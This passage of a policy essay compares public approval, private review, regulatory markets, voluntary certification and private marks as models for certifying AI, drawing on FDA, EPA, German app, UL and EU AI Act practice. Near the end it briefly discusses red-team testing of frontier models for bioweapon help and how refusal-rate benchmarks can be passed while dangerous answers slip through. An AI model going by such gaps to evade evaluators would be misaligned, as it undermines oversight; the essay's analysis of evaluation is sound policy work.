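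The Academy's panels reviewed such combinations and disliked many of them. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), which covers the dispute over one of them, reports that five panels examined fixed-ratio antibiotic combinations. Peltzman himself notes that the AMA was also very critical of combination drugs, because a doctor should usually choose the one ingredient the patient needs. Much of the waste could therefore have been in the group he left out.

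More seriously, the estimate depends on doctors finding out within four years whether a drug works. Many patients get better without treatment, and some get worse despite effective treatment. A doctor with 30 patients may never see the difference between a useless drug and a modestly helpful one, so a useless drug's sales could stay steady for decades. Peltzman does have some evidence that doctors learn, because the 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13% of their market share a year. But the AMA had recognised those drugs as doubtful, and the test cannot detect a useless drug that everyone thought worked.

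*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, treats the agency as a referee that decides how good a trial has to be before a drug can go on sale. Without a referee, a company that runs a cheap, poor trial can outcompete one that runs an expensive, careful trial, because buyers cannot easily tell the results apart. The reply accepts that a referee can also demand too much and raise the cost of research.

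Peltzman's evidence is therefore stronger on how far the law reduced the number of new drugs than on how much waste it prevented. The reduction was large, and Britain had no fall of the same size. His assessment of whether the lost drugs were worth having depends on an assumption about learning that the Drug Efficacy Study gives good reason to doubt.

The paper still had a long influence, which *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) traces through several presidents' economic reports. It also adds newer evidence. When the FDA gave priority to competition among generic drugs, it approved 73 generics a month from May 2017 to April 2019, up from 54 a month in the two years before. Prescription prices fell by 1.5% relative to other prices, after rising by 3.7%. This suggests that slow approval is expensive, but generics are copies of drugs that have already passed an efficacy review, so the evidence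 doesn't show whether private judges could replace that review.

Mulligan also argues that patients waiting for a treatment to be approved may turn to remedies outside the FDA's control that nobody has shown to be safe or effective. A strict efficacy rule can therefore increase the use of unproven products if it applies to only some of the alternatives.

### Private judgement after public approval

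American doctors still make many efficacy judgements without the FDA. Once the agency has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. Tabarrok's *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* cites a 1991 government study in which a third of prescriptions for cancer treatment were off-label. It also reports that after researchers found that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for antibiotics that the FDA had not approved for ulcers.

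Doctors making these judgements can consult private reference books called compendia, which list the uses that their expert reviewers accept. Tabarrok reports that one compendium recognised new uses an average of two and a half years before the FDA did. The listings also affected what insurers paid for. Under a New Mexico law, for example, a managed health plan could not refuse to pay for an off-label use if at least one standard compendium recognised it as safe and effective.

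Tabarrok sees off-label prescribing as a working model of private efficacy certification and asks why the law should treat a drug's first use differently. Klein and Tabarrok (2008), in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue Against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, put the question to about 500 physicians. Almost all opposed efficacy requirements for off-label uses, but most also opposed dropping the requirements for new drugs. Klein and Tabarrok asked whether these positions were inconsistent and considered whether the doctors simply preferred whatever system they had.

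A better defence of the doctors' position is that a doctor who prescribes an old drug for a new illness already knows the usual doses and many of the side effects, partly because the company had to run trials for the first use. If the law dropped that requirement, people judging new uses privately would have much less evidence. Off-label prescribing shows that private judgement can extend public approval, but it is little evidence of how well private judgement would work without that approval.

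The private sources also depend on the companies. Science-Based Medicine's *The Debate About Off-Label Prescriptions* describes companies that seek approval for an easy use and count on off-label sales for the harder ones. These companies also supply information to compendium writers, ghost-write research, and publish promising early results without the disappointing final ones. Even honest compendium reviewers can give bad advice if they see only the favourable studies. Unlike Tabarrok, Rosoff and Coleman (2011) argue in *The Case for Legal Regulation of Physicians' Off-Label Prescribing* that the law should regulate off-label prescribing.

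Two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, show what can go wrong when nobody measures the right outcome. The FDA approved them because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and many doctors believed that this would prevent cardiac arrest. In 1989 a trial by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a public body, found that the drugs were causing cardiac arrest instead. About 800,000 people were taking them or closely related drugs at the time. The FDA blamed off-label prescribing, but Tabarrok replies that the drugs also caused excess deaths in approved uses.

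Both the regulator and the doctors had made the mistake. A doctor whose patient dies after a heart attack cannot tell whether the drug was responsible, so the problem went unnoticed through years of ordinary use until researchers counted deaths in a controlled trial. A certifier could make the same mistake with an AI tool that improves a convenient score, such as the number of alerts a hospital answers, if nobody checks what happens to the patients.

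### Pesticides that the buyer can test

American pesticide law leaves much more of the judgment about efficacy to the buyer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register a pesticide before a company can sell it, and it examines the risks to people and the environment. But the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act lets the agency waive the requirement for efficacy data and register a product without deciding whether it works as claimed. EPA regulations waive the requirement for most products. The company must still test that its product works, and the agency can ask for the results in a particular case.

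The EPA's efficacy waiver is reasonable for a weedkiller. A farmer who sprays a field can see within weeks whether the weeds have died, compare the result with a neighbour's field, and buy another brand next season. The farmer also bears most of the loss if the product fails. The waiver lets the EPA spend its time on dangers the farmer cannot see, such as contaminated groundwater.

The regulations make an exception by requiring companies to submit efficacy data for products that claim to control microorganisms that threaten human health and that the user cannot readily see. For example, a hospital cleaner cannot tell by looking at a bed rail whether a disinfectant has killed the bacteria on it, and any that survive could infect the next patient. Companies must also submit efficacy data for products that claim to control rats or other animals that spread disease to people.

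In 2022 the EPA set data requirements for products against certain insects and other invertebrates, including termites as well as public health pests such as mosquitoes and ticks. A termite treatment seldom injures a stranger, but a homeowner may not discover that it failed until termites have damaged the house. The rules therefore reflect how visible a failure is and when it appears, as well as who it harms.

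The EPA must still consider benefits, because the Act requires it to prevent unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, taking account of a pesticide's costs and benefits. When the agency waives efficacy data, it in effect presumes that a product people keep buying does some good. That presumption is much safer for weedkillers than for tenant-screening software, whose buyer may never learn that it rejected the wrong person.

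### German health apps

Germany separates permission to sell a health app from the decision to pay for it. Under its Digital Healthcare Act of 2019, doctors can prescribe certain apps and the public health insurers must cover them. Such an app first needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the European rules on the safety and performance of medical devices. For the lowest-risk devices, the company can declare that its product complies. For riskier ones, a notified body, which is usually private, must certify this.

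The company then applies to BfArM, the federal agency for drugs and medical devices, to have its app listed in the directory of apps that insurers cover. BfArM normally accepts the CE mark as proof of safety and performance, but it can ask for more if it has good reason. It also checks data protection and whether the app has a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as better sleep, or an improvement in how patients manage their care, such as easier access to treatment.

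BfArM has three months to decide. A company with a suitable comparative study can get a permanent listing for its app. A company with only early data can ask for a provisional listing, but must give good reasons to expect a benefit and submit a plan for proving it. The provisional listing lasts up to 12 months, and BfArM can extend it by up to another 12. If the app still lacks proof after that, BfArM removes it from the directory.

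If the insomnia app lost its listing, it would keep its CE mark and people could still buy it with their own money, but the insurers would stop paying for it. BfArM can therefore impose a strong penalty without showing that the app is dangerous. The AMA's penalty was much weaker because a company could advertise in another journal. An app company cannot easily find another group of customers as large as Germany's publicly insured patients.

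The time limit also makes delay expensive for the company, which loses its income from German insurers if it runs out of time. In the American drug review, a company could keep selling an unproven product for as long as the case stayed open. The disadvantage of the German system is that the public pays for provisional apps before anyone knows whether they help, and some patients may use one instead of an effective treatment.

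The German split depends on the quality of the first check, because the second body does not necessarily repeat it. If the notified body overlooks a fault that makes the insomnia app give dangerous advice, BfArM may not check the app's safety again.

### Seals on dietary supplements

Under the US Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, the FDA does not approve dietary supplements for safety or effectiveness before they go on sale. A company must notify the agency in advance if it uses certain new ingredients. It may claim without prior approval that a product "supports" sleep or memory if it has evidence for the claim. The label must then state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat any disease.

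Private organisations have filled part of the gap. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, runs a voluntary programme that checks whether a supplement contains the listed ingredients in the stated amounts, without harmful levels of contaminants. The certifier NSF runs a programme for athletes that also tests for substances banned in sport. A contaminated protein powder could end an athlete's career, so athletes have a strong reason to look for NSF's seal and companies have a reason to pay for it.

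Neither seal shows that the supplement works. A bottle of memory pills could carry a seal because it contains the amount of plant extract stated on the label, even if the extract has no effect on memory. A shopper could easily take the seal as support for the memory claim printed beside it. A company can have a laboratory check the contents fairly cheaply, but a trial of memory would cost much more and might show that the pills do not work. As long as the company can sell the pills without a trial, it has little reason to run one.

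## Choosing how much to delegate to private bodies

FDA drug approval and private seals on supplements are near opposite ends of the range from public to private certification. A company needs the approval to sell a drug, but the seal is optional. For AI, a legislature has to decide who writes the requirements, who tests the product, who decides whether it passes, and who can withdraw permission if the product later proves dangerous. The table lists arrangements from most public to most private.

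| Arrangement | Who writes the requirements | Who tests | Who decides | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval | A public agency | Usually the developer, under the agency's rules | The agency | The agency |
| Private review, public decision | A public agency | The developer, with a private reviewer checking the file | The agency | The agency |
| Mandatory private certification | The legislature and regulator, with detail from standards bodies | A private certifier or laboratory | The certifier | The certifier, or the government by banning the product |
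| Regulatory market | The government sets outcomes and private regulators write the detailed rules | A private regulator | The private regulator | The private regulator, whose own licence the government can revoke |
| Voluntary certification with legal protection | A private body that the government has authorised | The private body | The private body | The private body can end the protection, but the product can stay on sale |
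| Private mark | A private body | The private body | The private body | The private body can withdraw only its mark |

### Public approval

Under public approval, a developer cannot release a product until a government agency agrees that it meets the requirements. The agency does not have to run the tests itself. Drug companies pay for the trials that the FDA judges, and an "FDA for AI" would probably also rely on developers for many of its tests.

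Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, wants an approval process for AI modelled on the FDA's. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence for widely deploying a frontier model, and possibly for developing one. They cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported pre-approval of certain AI systems.

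One argument for requiring approval is that it produces evidence. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The results of the Drug Efficacy Study support this. The institute also argues that companies have a strong reason to obey an agency that can keep them out of the market, while rich technology firms can budget for fines.

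Opponents mostly object to the delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after a White House adviser suggested releasing models only once "proven safe", cites the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for deaths while a good one awaits approval. It also expects approval to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits, and doubts that the US Constitution allows the government to license tools that generate speech.

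A six-month wait for approval would take up 40–60% of the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays in use. The FDA's review of the riskiest medical devices takes about that long, averaging 181 days according to Miller, Blanks and Yagi (2023), in *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*. The essay instead uses the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, which exaggerates the problem because most of those years are spent on research that a company would need to do anyway.

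An agency would also have trouble defining what it had approved. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer can update a model every few weeks and customers can connect it to new tools. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for considering approval regulation of frontier AI but acknowledges that governments must prepare before applying it.

Events in 2026 gave an example of approval without a law behind it. The White House had set up an officially voluntary evaluation process for frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that when the developer Anthropic expanded access to two of its models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not enforce the ban, so it shut the models down for weeks. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final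 framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear which models the process covered and whether it was really voluntary.

Cato opposes an FDA for AI because it expects regulatory capture and political favouritism. But it considers informal approval by the executive worse in some ways, because a statutory agency would have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. If a legislature rejects formal approval, an executive with other powers may still impose an informal version after a scare, with fewer protections for developers.

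### Private review with a public decision

The FDA has almost three decades of experience with a more limited kind of delegation. The makers of many low- and moderate-risk medical devices can get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency reviews about 3,000 of these applications a year. Under a 1997 law, a company with an eligible device can send its application to a private reviewer accredited by the FDA. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria and recommends a decision, and the agency should then decide within 30 days. The law excludes the riskiest devices, including permanent implants and those that keep patients alive.

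Few companies use the programme. Miller and colleagues report that private reviewers handled 9.3% of the applications in 2008 and 2.4% in 2020. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) counts 67 accepted files in the year to September 2025.

The private route is not clearly faster either. In that year a file took an average of 141 days from its arrival at the private reviewer to the FDA's decision. The reviewer's first assessment took 74 days, the FDA's review took 41, and most of the rest went to answering the FDA's questions. Applications sent straight to the FDA averaged 82 days under review, according to Miller and colleagues, but that figure leaves out the time companies took to answer questions. The average for private files fell to 106 days in the following six months, but about a third of the files from those months were still waiting for a decision, and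 slow files are more likely to be among them.

The main problem was that the FDA often repeated the private reviewers' work. Before a 2017 reform, a survey of FDA staff found major issues in 80% of the privately reviewed files. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that some reviewers had not explained why the new device was equivalent to the old one or even compared the two. In its 2018 plan for the programme, the FDA admitted that repeating the reviews had been "routine for many types of devices". It aimed for at least 85% of files to need no substantive second review by the end of September 2021.

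It is unclear whether the agency reached that target. Its 2026 report records 64 requests for more information on the 233 files completed since October 2022, but does not count repeated reviews. Miller and colleagues found that repeated reviews became more common during the pandemic. In 2021 the FDA removed one of its ten private reviewers for fraud, after the firm misrepresented who had made its final reviews and their qualifications.

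Some of the causes lay with the FDA and Congress. Until 2017 the law fixed the list of eligible devices, which included complex ones poorly suited to the programme. Private reviewers were also not allowed to see confidential records of earlier problems with similar devices, which FDA staff could consult. FDA staff remained responsible for the final decision, so they had good reason to check a file themselves if they doubted the reviewer.

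The FDA's checks made a difference. Private reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 completed files, but the FDA cleared only 203 and refused nine. Companies withdrew most of the others. The reviewers were not necessarily lenient, because they can help a company fix its application before sending it on, and a company with a hopeless case may give up early. But neither possibility explains why they recommended the nine devices that the agency refused.

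The 2018 plan included a sensible way to reduce the duplication. The FDA would repeat all of a new reviewer's early work. Once enough of it matched what its own staff would have done, the FDA would accept a set number of files before auditing another, auditing less often as the reviewer proved reliable. After a bad audit, it could go back to repeating all of the reviewer's work. An AI regulator could use the same method to find out which private assessors it can trust before giving them more authority.

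### Private certification required by law

The next step is to let the private body decide whether to certify a product. The maker of the X-ray tool could not sell it without a certificate from a private certifier designated by the government. The European Union uses this arrangement for many medical devices and some AI systems, and the US Federal Communications Commission uses it for radio transmitters.

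This avoids the duplicated work because no official has to approve each file, but it also removes the second opinion. If the private reviewers' recommendations had been final in the American device programme, the nine refused devices could have gone on sale. The reviewers might have been stricter if they had known that nobody would check their work, but they would also have had more to offer a company looking for an easy pass.

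The government can control the requirements without examining the products itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would then verify the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

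### Regulatory markets

A certifier normally checks a product against requirements that someone else has written. In a regulatory market, private bodies also write the detailed requirements, and they compete to do it well. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of this model. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

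Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. The first, the "technical deficit," is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn general aims, such as fairness or safety, into precise technical requirements quickly enough. Governments have tried to fill this gap with standards from private bodies such as ISO. But Hadfield and Clark point out that ISO's standard for managing AI lets each business set its own objectives and work out the technical details.

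Private standards committees end up making political choices, a problem known as the "democratic deficit". In 1836 a private institute could write safety rules for steamboat boilers because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but there is no such agreement on what makes a hiring algorithm fair. ISO has still published statistical measures of bias, and most members of its committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public also cannot easily inspect these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the copies.

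Self-driving cars show how the model would work:

1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every car company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator writes rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It might require access to data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes an accident.
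5. The government tracks the accident rate among each regulator's clients. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The first step would deal with the democratic deficit because elected governments would make the political choice. The technical deficit should shrink because private regulators could profit from inventing better methods and pay for engineers and research that a public agency could not afford. In principle, they would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because every licence would require the same outcome.

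A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine that some private regulators of face recognition would audit the training data, others would test the finished system statistically, and one would use panels of ordinary people. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusted. A company could then enter several markets under one regulator, even if those countries had not agreed on a single standard. But a company might lobby a country to accept a regulator that the country would otherwise reject.

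Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat in order to keep them. Governments might also fail to supervise the private regulators properly, as happened with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and at the US Federal Aviation Administration before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A government would still need its own technical experts, but it should need fewer to supervise five or ten private regulators than to supervise 1,000 companies.

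The market also needs enough customers. If six companies build frontier models and three private regulators share them equally, a regulator that loses one client loses half its income, so it would find it hard to be strict with either. One alternative is a single private regulator for the whole industry, so that no developer can take its business elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that AI companies and the US administration might agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under public supervision. This would stop regulators from competing to be lenient, but also from competing to invent better methods. The companies that fund the body might also gain a lot of influence over it.

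### Voluntary certification with legal protection

A government can also leave certification optional and reward the companies that choose it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that private bodies authorised and overseen by government should certify frontier developers that volunteer. In return, they would gain protection from some lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar exchange using independent verification organisations.

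A developer's financial incentive to get certified depends on how much it expects to lose in court. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year, including the extra precautions it requires. A developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in claims, and would avoid half of them with a certificate, saves $5 million by joining. If it expects to pay only $2 million, it has no financial reason to join. As of 2022, product liability law had not been much of a threat to American software makers, so protection from claims may be worth little for some harms. Stronger liability law would make that protection more valuable.

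Protecting certified developers from liability can leave victims without compensation. If a criminal uses a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from the developer, and the criminal probably cannot pay. A legislature can reduce this problem by having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but letting victims prove otherwise. This would be fairer to the hospital than complete immunity and would give the developer a reason to deal with dangers that the certifier missed, but it would also make the certificate worth less to the developer.

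Voluntary certification suits a government that cannot agree on mandatory rules, or that wants to try out certifiers before relying on them. It is less suited to preventing a catastrophe, because a reckless developer can skip certification and keep selling. The threat of lawsuits does little to deter a company that could never pay for the damage.

### Private marks and Underwriters Laboratories

A purely private mark brings no legal reward, so it works only if someone in the market cares whether a product carries it. The most successful American example began with fire insurers in the 1890s, as electric lighting spread and brought the risk of fires from bad wiring. In 1894, William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring for the 1893 Chicago world's fair, set up a testing laboratory with insurers' support. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards,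 tested products against them and let those that passed carry its mark.

The insurers had a reason to want honest tests because they paid for the fires and lost money if they trusted a bad laboratory. Shoppers could not tell whether a lamp had safe wiring, and its maker had an interest in selling it. Because insurers preferred tested equipment, manufacturers had a commercial reason to seek the mark. Local electrical inspectors also came to rely on it.

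The federal government added legal force much later. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency created in 1970, required many kinds of workplace equipment to have approval from a recognised laboratory. Its early rules named UL and one other laboratory, Factory Mutual. In 1988 it set up a programme to recognise any laboratory that met its criteria. UL then had to compete with other recognised laboratories for this work, and its private mark became part of a system of mandatory private certification.

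AI has no close equivalent of the fire insurers yet. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, and products such as lamps did not change after they left the factory. Insurers could perhaps learn the same way from frequent AI failures, such as errors in automated accounting. They would learn much less about a kind of disaster that has never happened, and its losses could exceed what any insurer could pay.

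### Whether governments can measure the results

The regulatory-market model works only if governments can tell good private regulators from bad ones by their results. This is realistic for car accidents. Suppose the limit is one injury crash per million miles, and each private regulator's clients drive 100 million miles a year. The clients of a regulator that just meets the limit will have about 100 injury crashes a year, while clients whose cars are twice as dangerous will have about 200. Chance might move either figure by 10 or 20, so a year of data would usually be enough to show which regulator is worse, after allowing for differences in roads and weather.

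The same method fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000 among one regulator's clients and 1 in 100 among another's. After ten years, the first regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the second still has a 90% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000, a government would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Revoking a regulator's licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

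Hadfield and Clark discuss a harm of this kind, the use of a frontier model to make biological weapons. They propose that licensed companies test each model by attacking it to try to get dangerous help. A public group of experts would license these companies if their work justified "high confidence" that the model was secure. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and could add specific measures as they learned more.

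Because the government could not observe how many attacks the testers had prevented, it would judge the quality of their methods instead. This may be a reasonable way to supervise testers, but it gives up much of what made the regulatory model attractive. The government's experts would need to understand the methods about as well as the testers did, so its lack of technical expertise would remain a problem. The experts would also partly decide how much risk to accept, a choice that was supposed to belong to elected governments.

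A government could use a substitute measure. Chinese technical rules for generative AI, which Hadfield and Clark describe, require a set of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Any competent laboratory can check this. But a model could pass while answering 25 of the 500 forbidden questions, and someone planning an attack may need only one good answer. A private regulator paid to meet the target would also have little reason to look for dangers outside the question set.

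A better substitute would be to test the private regulators themselves. The government could have its experts hide several dangerous flaws in a model, then count how many each regulator found. A regulator that found only two out of ten would be hard to trust, and even one that found all ten would have shown only that it could find flaws the government's experts had thought of.

Poor measurement of safety matters more when private regulators compete. Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost because the licence requires them all to achieve the same level of safety. If the government cannot measure safety, it cannot enforce that requirement, and testing less may be the cheapest way to win clients. A public agency could not measure the risk of a catastrophe any better, but it would not lose customers by being strict. The difficulty of measuring rare harms therefore weakens the case for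 competition more than the case for using private experts, whom the government could hire directly.

### Matching the arrangement to the product

The first thing to consider is how easily failures can be measured. If they are frequent and easy to count, as with car accidents, a legislature can safely let private regulators choose their methods and judge the regulators by their results. This approach also suits the X-ray tool fairly well, since hospitals eventually learn which patients had a collapsed lung and can report the cases the tool missed. It would suit a tenant-screening tool only if the government itself looked for wrongly rejected applicants. If nobody can count the harms in time, the government needs to check the assessor's work directly.

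A mistake by the private body matters more when the possible harm is severe. If the harm would be irreversible, a public decision before release is worth some delay, even if private experts do most of the testing. The FDA programme excluded life-supporting devices from private review for this reason.

Fast change favours private bodies that can revise their methods without waiting for a new law, but it does not mean they should also make the final decision. Congress could have let the FDA update its list of eligible devices long before 2017 without giving private reviewers any more power. Similarly, a legislature can set the aims in statute and let an agency change the technical requirements.

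A shortage of public staff is a reason to delegate, but it also limits how much a government can delegate, because overseeing private certifiers takes staff too. A government with no experts of its own could not tell whether its certifiers were any good. Miller and colleagues want private reviewers to take on more of the simple devices, partly because the FDA struggles to hire doctors and engineers. They also suggest that the agency keep a minimum share of the reviews so that its own staff do not lose their experience. According to an assessment that the consultancy Booz Allen wrote for the FDA, the agency had to provide training, regular updates and checks on recognition even though there were only nine private reviewers, which handled about 2% of the applications.

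A list of licensed certifiers can make a market look more competitive than it is. The FDA's 2026 report lists nine private reviewers, but two of them received 65 of the 67 files accepted in the year to September 2025. If either had closed or lost its recognition, companies would have had little real choice. Before making private certification mandatory, a legislature should count the bodies that have done the work well, rather than those that have applied for a licence. If there are only one or two, it can start by having private bodies do the reviews while the public regulator makes the decisions, then delegate more decisions as more reviewers prove reliable.

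## Third-party assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these arrangements. It requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and who carries it out depends on what the system is for. A company that sells hiring software does its own assessment. The maker of the X-ray tool must have it assessed by a notified body, which is usually a private certifier. A company that sells face recognition to the police may have to submit its system to a public authority.

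The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and amended the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text.

### Who assesses which system

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes biometric identification, exam marking, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum decisions. Or the system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under another EU law, such as the law on medical devices or lifts. Article 43 then determines who assesses the system.

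| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits and other listed uses apart from biometrics | The maker |
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards in full | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometric system that follows no harmonised standards, or only part of them | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where the rules call for a notified body | A public authority |
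| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires |

For most listed uses, the maker follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, meets the Act's rules. It reviews its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that it developed the system as the documents describe. The maker then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to see the file before the product goes on sale, but the maker keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

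Many of these systems would fail the earlier test for letting makers check their own claims, because the people affected did not choose the systems and cannot easily undo the harm. A European counterpart of Michigan's MiDAS, which falsely flagged thousands of people for benefit fraud, would probably be high-risk, since the list covers systems that public authorities use to revoke or reclaim benefits, but its maker would still assess it alone. The tenant-screening tool might fall outside the high-risk rules entirely, because the list includes software that scores people's creditworthiness but does not mention software that reports arrest records to landlords.

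The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new statute. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But under internal control the evidence stays in the makers' own files, so the Commission will learn little about how well it works unless national authorities request and check many of those files.

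Biometric systems include software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them by sensitive traits or infers their emotions. The Act treats them more strictly than other listed uses, but a company that has followed harmonised standards in full can still choose internal control, even if it is selling face recognition to the police. For such a sale, a public authority assesses the system only when the company would otherwise need a notified body. That authority also enforces the rules for products already on the market, so it may later have to find fault with a system it approved.

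The Omnibus added a different arrangement for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment such a system needs and assigns the work to a notified body. The company pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. Under the ordinary procedure, the company may choose any notified body, so a body that gets its work from the Commission has less reason to please the company. This arrangement will cover few systems, however, because it excludes AI in regulated products and the makers of most other listed systems do their own assessments.

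### What a notified body examines

Suppose a company sells casinos a camera system that recognises gamblers who have asked to be kept out, and has not followed any harmonised standard. The company applies to a notified body and states in writing that it has not made the same application to another one. The body examines the company's quality management system and then the technical file, which must describe the training data, the tests, the accuracy for different groups of people and how staff can overrule the system.

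The notified body can have full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only after every other reasonable means has proved insufficient. The body therefore usually reviews the company's evidence, as the FDA does with drug trials.

A review of documents can miss faults, such as the uneven performance that Autischer and colleagues found only by testing their emotion-reading model. A notified body that accepts a neat set of test reports might miss a similar fault. The Act allows the body to investigate further but lets it decide when it is satisfied, and each extra test takes time that the client may not want to pay for.

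If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The body audits the company periodically and can retest the system. If the system fails, the body must give detailed reasons and tell the other notified bodies about the refusal. A company whose training data fell short has to retrain the system before it applies again.

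### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Each member state has a notifying authority that vets certifiers. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from the German regulator, explains that "notification" is the official notice to the Commission and the other member states that a certifier has passed this check. They then have two weeks to object if the certifier used accreditation as evidence of its competence, or two months if it relied on other documents.

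A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. It cannot design or market high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It also needs liability insurance and permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. Staffing is the hardest requirement to meet, for the same reason that regulators struggle to hire such people.

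The Omnibus uses a list of codes to tie each certifier's designation to particular products and technologies. To assess the X-ray tool, a certifier would need the code for medical devices and the code for AI that processes images. If the company added a chatbot that explained the scans, the certifier would also need the code for generative AI. The codes should stop a firm that knows lifts and simple software from certifying a medical chatbot, but they also divide a small supply of certifiers into smaller groups.

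If a notified body falls short of its obligations, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It must also require the body to cancel any certificates it should not have issued. If the state does not act, the Commission can. Properly issued certificates from a body that has lost its designation stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Where only one or two other bodies hold the relevant codes, a state may hesitate to remove a failing one because its clients would have few alternatives.

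### What the standards decide

European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that a notified body or authority must start from the assumption that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that its system meets those requirements.

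The main objection is the "democratic deficit" that Hadfield and Clark describe, in which private committees make political choices. Suppose the casino system wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 white visitors and 3 in 1,000 black visitors. The Act requires the company to look for bias in its data but sets no maximum for such a gap, so the committee that writes the standard decides what counts as fair enough. The system would fail a standard that allows one group's error rate to be no more than twice another's, but it could pass one that only tells companies to measure and report the gap.

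The Act's safeguards include a call for balanced representation of interests in the committees and a requirement that the Commission assess each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. If standards are late or deal poorly with fundamental rights, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. But it can do this only after requesting a standard, and only if it does not expect a suitable one within a reasonable time. It therefore cannot simply reserve questions of fairness and acceptable risk for itself and leave the test methods to the committees, though it can put instructions in its request.

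The objection is much weaker for test methods. The companies' engineers may well know best how to photograph faces under poor lighting, and a committee is a reasonable place to agree on it.

### How the Act deals with performance

The assessment covers performance under Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, such as an X-ray that arrives upside down. The maker must state in the instructions how accurate the system is, how accuracy was measured, and which known conditions could lower it.

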